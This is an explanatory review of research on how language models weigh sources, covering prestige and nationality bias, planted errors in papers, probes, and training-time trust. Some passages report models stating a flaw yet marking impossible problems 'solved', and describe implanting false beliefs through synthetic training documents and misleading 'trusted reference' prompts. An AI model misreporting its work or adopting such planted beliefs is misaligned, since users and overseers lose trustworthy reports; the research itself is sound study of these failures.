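The mild instruction raised the flip rate in each of the three most advanced models, by 2.4 to 4.8 points. The increase was statistically significant for the three together (p = 0.02) but not for any one of them. The rate may have risen because the instruction didn't mention venue, the credential with the largest weight, so a model that followed the instruction could have relied on venue more.

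Khan and colleagues also had little success with the AllSides articles when they told models not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources". In some cases, models then chose left-leaning or centrist articles more often. Models responded better when told what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to put price first. An operator who wants a model to judge papers by their methods may therefore get better results by asking for that and removing the credentials from the input than by asking the model to ignore them.

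### Nationality and AI authorship

The stated author of an opinion can also affect how much a model agrees with it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (a preprint of an article in *Science Advances*), Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, first with no author given and then with nine attributions, such as "a person from China" or "a LLM from France".

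When the statements had no author attached, average agreement was above 90% for almost every pair of models. Attributing them to a person from China lowered average agreement in all four models, and most in DeepSeek's, which is Chinese. DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 percentage points overall. On international politics it fell by 24.4 points, compared with only 2.6 for o3-mini.

The models' explanations suggest that attribution changed some scores because the models were rating how well the opinion fitted its supposed author, although the prompt asked how far they agreed with it. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese author to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly lowered its score for a statement supporting universal public healthcare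 from 0.95 to 0 when the statement was attributed to an American. Rating opinions this way would also explain why the effect depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, for example, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person.

In Germani and Spitale's study, whether the author was human or an AI hardly mattered. Attributing a statement to an unnamed language model changed average agreement by less than one point in every model. But *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a large effect when AI judges compared literary texts for style. Reversing the "human" and "AI" labels moved their choices by 34.3 points towards whichever text carried the human label, compared with 13.7 points for human judges. The two results are compatible. A small preference can change which of two texts a judge picks, but it may barely move separate ratings like those Germani and Spitale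 collected, most of which were already near the top of the scale. Reversing the labels also makes the measured effect larger, because one text gains the human label while the other loses it.

The name of a particular AI can also matter. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), three models scored blog posts under true and false labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post.

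A user can test for such effects without knowing the right answer. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about Germani and Spitale's work, suggests asking the model to evaluate a text once with its source named and once without. If the two evaluations differ by more than repeated runs normally do, the source has affected the result.

### Why some studies find strong effects and others find none

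The effect a study finds depends partly on how finely it measures a judgement, because a paper can lose a few points for quality without falling below the threshold for acceptance. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from a leading journal, presented under 40 invented author names and four real universities. Papers attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus received lower quality scores in every field than the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effect on decisions to reject was smaller, and most of it disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

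*Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that model reviewers favored high-status institutions even where their final ratings looked neutral. The preference appeared in "soft" ratings, which average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Suppose a model gives a paper from a famous university a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives the same paper from an obscure university a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. If it reports the more likely score, both papers get a 7, but the soft ratings are 7.4 and 7.1. One simulation of peer review found no effect of author identity, but it may have missed a small one for this reason.

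Results also depend on which other credentials the model is given. Jinadu and colleagues present their near-zero weight for affiliation as evidence against the view that institutional prestige drives the bias, citing Howell and colleagues for that view. But they also gave their models the venue, citations and h-indices, which could make the university largely redundant. Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only a name and a university, so it had no better evidence of the author's standing. Affiliation may therefore have a substantial effect when it is given without other credentials, but very little when the journal is also named.

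A credential should also matter more when it bears on the question. Khurana and colleagues found that a citation's venue made almost no difference to models' errors about facts. Appearing in *Nature* doesn't make a familiar fact any truer, and a model may already have learned it in training. Venue is more relevant when the task is to choose a paper, because it is evidence about the paper being judged.

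Authority matters less when the model can compare the content for itself. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, five models' average accuracy changed by between −1 and +8 points across four datasets when an authority supported the worse of two full replies. Their average accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points, depending on the subject, when the authority supported a wrong exam answer.

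Authority has less effect when a model can work out the answer, as results from the two main DeepSeek models show. It lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, by 27 points in mathematics and 18 in history. DeepSeek-R1, which does, lost only 3 points in mathematics but still lost 17 in history, where careful reasoning can't replace a missing fact. Reasoning doesn't always help, however. A smaller reasoning model built from Llama lost 32 points in history, nearly twice as many as Llama itself.

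### When using prestige is a bias

Selective journals reject weak papers, so publication in one is evidence of quality. Jinadu and colleagues still consider a recommendation biased if it changes with a paper's credentials, because the user asked for a relevant paper and the model didn't disclose that it was using prestige to choose. They would make an exception if the user had asked for highly cited work.

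Their rule is too strict for a request that leaves the criterion open. An abstract shows what a paper is about, so once a model has read it, the venue adds little information about relevance. But an abstract doesn't show whether the authors ran their experiments properly, which the venue's reviewers may have checked. This matters under the neutral instruction, because a user who wants the paper that "best addresses the query" presumably wants it to be sound as well. Under the strong instruction, the user has told the model not to use the venue, so a model that still does is disobeying, however good the evidence is.

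How often a model picks the more prestigious source can't show whether it gives prestige too much weight. Suppose 80% of the papers at one venue are sound and 60% at another, and a model must choose between two equally good abstracts, one from each. If it always picks the first venue's paper, it will get a sound one 80% of the time, compared with 70% if it tosses a coin. It should still pick the first venue's paper every time if the figures are 61% and 60%.

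A fair test would give the less prestigious paper better content and find the point at which the model switches. The odds that a paper is sound are 4 to 1 at the first venue and 1.5 to 1 at the second. Suppose a check of the second paper gives a result that is *L* times as likely if the paper is sound as if it isn't. The model should then prefer the second paper when:

1.5 × *L* > 4, or *L* > 2.67

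A model that still picks the first paper when *L* is 5 has authority bias, and one that switches when *L* is 2 gives the venue too little weight. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Jinadu and colleagues measured how reliable their sources were, so their results can't show which error the models make. Khan and colleagues say they take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

Peer review needs a stricter standard, because a journal's reputation is useful only if its reviewers judged the papers on their content. If a reviewer favours a paper because its author works at Harvard, its publication partly reflects Harvard's reputation, and a reader who trusts both the university and the journal counts the same evidence twice. Howell and colleagues accordingly define bias in review as failing to apply the same criteria to every submission. By that definition, a reviewer who used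 affiliation would be biased even if affiliation predicted quality perfectly.

Removing the names may not be enough to hide who wrote a paper. GPT-4o mini could identify from the text alone who had really written six of the ten papers, and Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Recommendations can create a similar loop. If assistants favour highly cited papers, more researchers will read and cite those papers, and the new citations will look like further evidence of quality even though the assistants' preference partly caused them.

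The nationality effect is much harder to defend. An author's country has no bearing on whether an argument for Taiwan's independence is good. If anything, a Chinese author should make the argument more credible, not less. Goldman advises novices to look for signs that a source has an interest in what it claims, and a Chinese author who contradicts the Chinese government is unlikely to be doing so out of loyalty to it.

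## Experiments on whether models check what a source says

To test whether a model checks what a text says, researchers can keep the source fixed and add a mistake to the text. Swapping only the source's name tests just the effect of its reputation. If a model trusts the faulty version as much as the correct one, it may be unable to detect the mistake, or it may have that ability but not use it. Better instructions could help only in the second case, so the most useful experiments also ask the model about the mistake directly.

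### A dissenting analyst in a work thread

Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley of Amazon ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. An AI assistant reads a workplace message thread in which four sources disagree about a number, and a colleague asks it for its best estimate. In one thread, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers another company keeps. A senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and the firm's analyst each give a figure. Two other threads are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

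The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

- A bare estimate, such as 75% retention.
- The estimate with a plausible method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts.
- The same method with valid statistics, including a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%.
- The same method with impossible statistics, including an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%.
- The estimate with technical jargon that doesn't suit the task.
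- The same jargon with a statistic attached.

They measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index (SPI):

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

Suppose the other three sources say 85%, 82% and 80%, which average 82.3%, and the analyst says 49%. A model that answers 55% has moved 27.3 of the 33.3 points from that average to the analyst's figure, so its SPI is 0.82. An SPI of 0 means the model gave the others' average, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure.

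Pradhan and Goley ran more than a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. When the analyst was the only dissenter, adding a plausible method with valid statistics raised the average SPI by 0.445 over giving an estimate alone. Unsuitable jargon barely raised it. Stressing the partner's seniority made no measurable difference, and disclosing conflicts of interest changed the SPI by only 0.018 on average. The models therefore responded far more to what the analyst wrote than to anyone's rank. But a description of a method can be persuasive whether or not the numbers that follow it make sense.

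### Can the models see the flaw?

The retention figure is easy to check. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of samples, and its width depends mainly on the sample size. For a rate of 75% among 2,400 customers:

Standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.88 percentage points

95% interval = 75% ± 1.96 × 0.88 points, or about 73.3% to 76.7%

The interval should be about 3.5 points wide, but the analyst reports one of 0.06 points, roughly 58 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require about eight million customers.

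Pradhan and Goley showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. Every model criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

| Thread | Impossible statistic | Reviews that named the flaw |
|---|---|---:|
| Customer retention | Interval 0.06 points wide | 95–100% |
| Disease prevalence | Correlation of 0.97, when noisy data should limit it to about 0.75 | 75–97% in five models, 20% in GPT 5.4 |
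| Advertising | *p*-value of 0.00003 | 0–23% |

The models mostly failed in advertising, where the flaw is also the most debatable. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance. The analyst compares 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to choose seven of them to see the advertisements. A permutation test compares the real result with the result for every other choice, so it can't give a *p*-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message never says that the analyst used this test. It reports a return of 4.2 with an interval of 3.1 to 5.3, and the usual formula would turn that into a *p*-value far below 0.00003 for the claim that the campaign did better than break even. A model that didn't object to 0.00003 may have assumed a different test.

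### How much impossible statistics add

The models moved closer to the analyst's position when he gave valid statistics along with his method than when he gave the method alone. Impossible statistics produced about 74% as much additional movement, averaged over the three threads. They should have produced none, and a suspicious reader might trust the analyst less than if he had given no statistics.

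That average combines very different results. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of the total influence on a model's estimate. With four sources, an equal share would be 25%. The table gives the analyst's share in the two threads where most models could name the flaw.

| Model | Retention: method only | Retention: valid statistics | Retention: impossible statistics | Disease: method only | Disease: valid statistics | Disease: impossible statistics |
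|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention thread, Opus, Sonnet and GPT 5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit. They treated the analyst much as if he had reported no statistics, without penalizing him for the error. The other three models gave the impossible interval between half and two-thirds of the credit they gave a valid one. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time when his interval was valid and 52% when it was impossible.

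The disease thread is much stronger evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. Opus and Sonnet named the flaw in at least 96% of their reviews, yet every model gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one. The impossible correlation was 0.97 and the valid one was 0.71, so the flawed result looks better unless the reader checks whether the data could produce it. A model can spot the narrow interval from the numbers in the message alone, but to spot the impossible correlation it has to know how noisy such data usually are. Models may recall that knowledge when asked for a review, but not when combining four estimates.

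### Noticing a flaw and using the figure anyway

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Pradhan and Goley had another model check this text for doubts about the impossible statistic. It found them in 12% to 29% of trials in the retention thread, depending on the model tested, and in at most about 6% in the other two threads. Noticing the flaw often made little difference to the conclusion. Opus questioned the interval in 15% of retention trials and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those, while Sonnet questioned it in 29% and endorsed him in 48% of those. In one trial, Sonnet wrote that the interval "seems unrealistically precise", then gave the analyst significant weight "despite the suspiciously tight CI" and settled on 52% to 55%, close to his figure of 49%.

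Endorsing the analyst isn't necessarily a mistake. The other three sources described no method, and an analyst who reports a bad interval may still have counted the customers correctly. The rates are also approximate. In a sample of 100 reasoning texts, a human reader and the model judge agreed that 13 expressed doubt. The reader found 11 more that the judge had missed, and the judge marked eight that the reader hadn't.

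A later experiment shows the same gap between noticing and acting in newer models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other was identical except for a changed value or assumption that made it impossible. For example, a gauge might show that the end of a beam had moved down when the rest of the data implied it had lifted. Models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve" and were not warned that a problem might be faulty.

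Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra each rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain such differences. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 on a separate set of 25 solvable ones (16 versus 19), yet it rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a combined 12 impossible problems, though they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of these, the model then solved a corrected version and reported the original problem as "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply.

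When Yang and Wang changed the status "cannot solve" to "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from nine. But it also solved only 19 of the 30 valid problems, down from 24. Results could also vary between runs with the same prompt, and Opus 5 rejected from 12 to 29 impossible problems. The strongest models' perfect scores came from problems with no competing sources, so they don't show how those models would handle a thread like the analyst's.

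### Signals inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of the flaw in the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activity. A probe's score, called AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They trained each probe on one thread and tested it on another, which kept it from relying on words that appeared in only one setting.

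The probes distinguished a plausible method from unsuitable jargon, with average scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, but barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones, with scores of 0.52 and 0.56. When the models saw only the analyst's message, the scores for statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that a signal of numerical validity exists but that the presence of other sources suppresses it.

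Their results support a weaker conclusion. The figures for messages shown alone also count a probe as successful if it is consistently wrong. For instance, a probe trained on the disease message got every retention example backwards, and the researchers scored this as perfect separation. Such a probe has found a difference between the messages, but not a shared sign that the numbers are invalid. In the full retention thread, a probe trained and tested on that thread alone scored 0.995 in OLMo, so information that distinguished the two intervals was still present, although the probe may have detected the unusual digits rather than their impossibility. The two models seem to lack a general signal for bad statistics, which would fit a failure to do the calculation better than the suppression of a finished result.

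Another test showed that the description of the method, which a probe can read from the model's representations, also affects the estimate. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of that text and then restored it one layer at a time, which brought back much of the original estimate. The pattern was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. Later training didn't fix the problem in OLMo. Over four stages, the gap in SPI between a plausible method and unsuitable jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

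### Telling a model to check

If models can see a flaw but don't look for it, asking them to look should help. Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the assistant's standing instructions. The first, a general request to evaluate the sources critically, did little. The second told the model to check that each source's numbers were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. An operator normally couldn't write such a list, because it requires knowing the mistakes in advance.

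The table gives the SPI when the analyst was the only dissenter. Each cell lists the value for impossible statistics first, then the value for valid ones.

| Model | No added instruction | Statistical instruction | Checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
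| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because any instruction that clearly reduced trust in impossible statistics also reduced trust in valid ones. The term describes the effect of the statistical instruction well for most models. Sonnet, for example, lowered its trust in both kinds of statistics by about the same amount.

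It is too harsh on the checklist, which widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. GPT 5.4's trust fell by 0.22 for the impossible statistics and only 0.04 for the valid ones, which is close to selective discernment. Opus came nearly as close with the statistical instruction alone. Among the weaker models, the checklist made Qwen and OLMo trust the analyst more, even when his statistics were impossible. So a stronger model can separate good numbers from bad ones fairly well if it knows what to look for, but only Opus did much of this when it had to find the flaw itself.

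### Errors planted in research papers

An assistant that reviews a paper has no rival sources to distract it and has been asked to be critical. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested whether that is enough for models to notice errors. Two models reviewed 55 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR, in which Alharbi had planted 145 errors. Each error contradicted something else in the paper's text or figures, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge.

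The models found 12.1% of the errors under the ordinary instructions and 22.2% when told to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures. Some of the errors they missed required only a simple comparison. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model found any sentence that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell where the tables showed it rising. The models found fewer errors when they were given the figures, and half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway.

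Alharbi also attributed the papers to authors at famous universities, to authors at obscure invented ones, or to no one. The attribution affected neither the scores nor the number of errors the models found. The result for scores is weak evidence against prestige bias, because the models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Their average scores for different groups of papers ranged from 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The result for errors is more informative, but the models found so few errors that a famous name could not have reduced their scrutiny much.

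The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are open models well behind the strongest ones, so 12.1% is weak evidence of what current systems can do. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on 713 papers, each with an error that undermined one of its main claims. GPT 5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name up to ten suspicious passages, but only 9.0% when it had to name one.

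Xi and colleagues designed FLAWS to be hard. They had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write the errors, then discarded any error that the model that wrote it could find. After all the difficulty filters, only 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's were left. This helps explain why GPT 5 did worse on FLAWS than the GPT-5-based checker of published papers, which found 60% of planted mistakes that had not been filtered this way.

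A model that misses an error once may well be able to find it on another attempt. GPT 5 had missed all of its own errors that remained after filtering, yet it found 30.9% of them in the main experiment. This figure exaggerates the improvement, because the papers were in a different format the second time and the scoring was more lenient.

### Stronger models and more thorough procedures

GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT 5, found more than half of the planted errors in three tests from 2026. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them. A review program that used the same model found 71.6% by going through each paper one passage at a time and keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so with a single prompt it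 missed some of the errors because of how it read the paper.

The program's more thorough reading raised detection of false claims from 67% to 83%, but detection of small changes to formulas and numbers, such as a flipped sign, rose only from 46% to 47%. The miscalculated glacier average is most like this second kind of error.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and separately varied the model reviewing them, its instructions and its tools. On the astrophysics papers, replacing a one-sentence request for a review with 978 lines of instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 36.7% to 53.3%. GPT-5.5 detected about 60% of the errors with either prompt, which suggests that it was already making most of the checks it could make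 without tools.

Tools helped with checks that required more than reading the paper itself. With the long instructions, Opus 4.7 found 79% of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers in a single reply and 91% when it could write and run programs. Most systems did badly at finding misrepresented citations, because that requires knowledge of the cited paper's contents. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer, Skepthical, that has to fetch and read the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

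Some errors, such as omissions, leave a reviewer nothing to compare or recalculate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting important information. GPT-5.5 found 71. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would have asked whether they had.

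Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered papers and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. When Nguyen and colleagues offered their program to the public, users voted for its comments more often than against them, but 109 of the 283 comments they voted against were false alarms. None of these three tests included GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which did so well on the impossible mechanics problems. The best current models may therefore find more errors than the systems tested.

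### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A model can also check a document against what it learned in training, as the reviewers may have done with machine-learning citations. This needs no search or calculation, but either the document or the model could be wrong.

Which one to believe depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose documents of a certain kind are right 97% of the time, and the model's own answers are right 90% of the time when it is this confident. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that two wrong answers never coincide. If the two disagree, the probability that the document is right is:

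0.97 × 0.10 / (0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10) ≈ 0.76

The model should accept the document. If its own answers are right 99% of the time, the probability falls to 0.24, and it should reject the same document. A rule to always follow the document, or always follow memory, would be wrong in one of these cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) therefore argues that knowledge conflicts "need a prior, not a rule". A prior is an estimate of how likely each answer is before the model weighs the conflict.

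A model's memory is a particularly poor guide to things that change. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models on documents that exist in several versions over time. Without documents, the best model, GPT-5, averaged 35.4%. The Claude model averaged 25.9%, partly because it often declined to answer, but it averaged 64.4% with the documents in its input. A correct document also led models to reject false assumptions that they otherwise accepted in questions. Models that relied on their memory over the documents would have lost much of this benefit, and the same habit may be why some assistants deny real news from after their training.

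*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) deals with outdated passages that override answers the model would have got right. A model should trust a newer document more on a changing fact, but it can do this only if the passage still carries its date and the model can roughly estimate how recent its own knowledge is. For facts that don't change, a document's age matters much less, and a model's confidence in what it remembers may be good grounds for rejecting a false passage. Kim and colleagues' tests with false evidence showed that models sometimes abandon such knowledge anyway.

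A model may accept a false claim in a document because its own knowledge was too weak, or because the document kept it from using knowledge it still had. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses prompts that can help distinguish these cases. One tells the model that "a trusted reference" confirms a false answer. In others, a user contradicts the model or insists repeatedly. Further prompts ask the model to answer again from its own knowledge, either in the same conversation or in a new one. If a model accepted the reference's false answer but answers correctly in the new conversation, it still had the knowledge and had failed to use it.

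## How deference arises in training and where it shows inside models

If a model drops a correct answer it would otherwise give because a trusted reference contradicts that answer, it must have learned in training to trust references. The main stage of training rewards a model only for predicting text and provides no list of reliable sources, but the choice of text and the patterns within it can still teach the model to rely more on some sources than on others. Researchers have tested this by training models on text whose sources they control. Others have looked inside trained models for the signals that make them follow a source.

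### Reputation in the choice of training text

Reputation starts to matter when developers choose training data. They commonly filter out web pages that look poorly written or come from disreputable sites, and they may show the model a favoured collection, such as an encyclopaedia, several times. Neither step checks whether particular statements are true. If a model sees Wikipedia four times and other pages once, it sees a wrong date on Wikipedia as often as it would if the date appeared on four other pages.

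Models may learn less from identical repetitions than this count suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. They report that when each person's facts always appeared in the same sentences, models memorised the text but could use almost none of it to answer questions. Models could use the facts when the wording varied. An error that many writers have paraphrased may therefore do more harm than one that a developer has repeated word for word.

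### Learning which label to trust

Filtering and repetition work even when the model has no information about a text's source. The idea that a model could also learn to trust a label comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2023). Its experiment used labels with no prior meaning, so any trust in them had to come from training.

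The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then wrote definitions that linked aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags.

In the first stage, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases and on separate questions and answers about them. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers. For example, if a definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag never matched, so one might say that abc was Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK.

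In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model more often answered as though a definition were true if it had the first tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The model had learned during training to learn more from one source than from another. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because no part of the training procedure was designed to produce it.

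Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When the tags were unrelated to whether a definition was right, the model relied only on whether the definition fitted the answers. When the tags were 95% reliable, they mattered more than the fit. The model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source, even though it had trained on answers that showed which definitions were true. This is closer to authority bias than the results of most of the prompting experiments, because the source's reliability is known and the model had direct evidence against the false definitions.

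The model may have learned distrust more than trust. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two training stages. The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and in the main series of models it became noticeable at one billion parameters.

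One possible explanation involves gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. If a definition and a question about the same alias push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. The researchers measured this before the second stage, using new definitions:

Alignment = average of cos(gradient of definition, gradient of related question and answer)

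A value of 1 means that the two push in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. Alignment was higher for the reliable tag. Existing theory predicts that training on larger batches of examples weakens such alignment. Larger batches did weaken the effect, but they also made the model worse at the task overall.

The effect seems unlikely to come from the model looking up a definition's tag when it answers, because a probe could not recover the tag from the model's activity in the standard version of the experiment. The source seems to have affected how well the model learned a claim without leaving a record of where the claim came from. If ordinary training works the same way, asking a model why it believes something may not reveal that a source's reputation influenced the belief.

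The tags in this experiment indicated agreement with the rest of the training data, which does not guarantee truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could come to trust widespread conspiracy theories because the theories seem to support one another. Websites that copy each other could look reliable in the same way, like Goldman's guru and his followers.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar test with named sources. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also contained an unlabelled description that matched one outlet. The researchers asked GPT-3 about the other 20. When TechNews matched the unlabelled description for 75% of the 40, the model gave TechNews's description of the other chatbots 92% of the time. This is sensible deference, since the model had no other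 evidence about them. But the test only required the model to recall a description, and early tests that required it to act on one were inconclusive.

### Web addresses in training text

In real training text, a document's web address could serve as its source label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts an address such as en.wikipedia.org above each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% omits the addresses so that the finished model doesn't depend on them.

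Including documents' web addresses can make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) matched the average score across nine tasks of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for each document's educational quality, or for its topic and format, did not noticeably speed up training. If addresses helped mainly by marking good text, the quality labels should have helped too. Addresses may help because they indicate more precisely what sort of text to expect.

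The labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known rules and found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts and better on long ones. Given little text, they were worse at inferring what kind of document it came from.

These studies measured prediction and general performance, so they don't show whether a model believes a claim more because it came from Wikipedia. A study by Allen-Zhu and Li came closer. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, it found that a model answered questions about useful documents better when a fixed string preceded them in training. But "useful" meant that the training data contained many documents about the same subject, so the string marked frequency rather than accuracy. A test of trust would have to train a model on contradictory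 claims about new facts from two websites and check which version it learned.

### False facts implanted through documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model comes to believe false claims it is trained on. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set of documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

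For most facts, the model behaved as if it believed the claim. It used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and it defended the claim against another model that argued with it for four turns. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false lowered its belief only slightly. The model held the claims much less firmly when the researchers put them in its standing instructions instead of training it on them. It used them in its work but often gave them up when challenged.

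Models trained on blatantly false claims believed them less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This resembles the earlier failure to act on impossible statistics.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the documents' apparent credibility mattered. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, to cite believable invented ones, or to remove every affiliation. The model's belief was about the same in each case. It depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly. Replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced belief on some tests, but it also made many of the documents more generic.

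This experiment and the tag experiment tested different things, so their results may not conflict. Random tags predicted which definitions were true, so using them could improve the model's predictions. In the implanted documents, every source supported the same claim, and no name helped to predict anything. Belief was also near its maximum on at least one test, which would make a modest effect of credibility hard to see. A corpus in which famous institutions said 350°F and unknown bloggers said 450°F would be a better test of whether names matter during training.

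An older study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), found a clearer effect of credibility. It presented false information as Twitter posts, blogs, news reports and research papers, and models' accuracy fell at each step in that order. But research papers differ from tweets in wording as well as standing, so this may be the same effect that Slocum and colleagues saw when they removed technical language.

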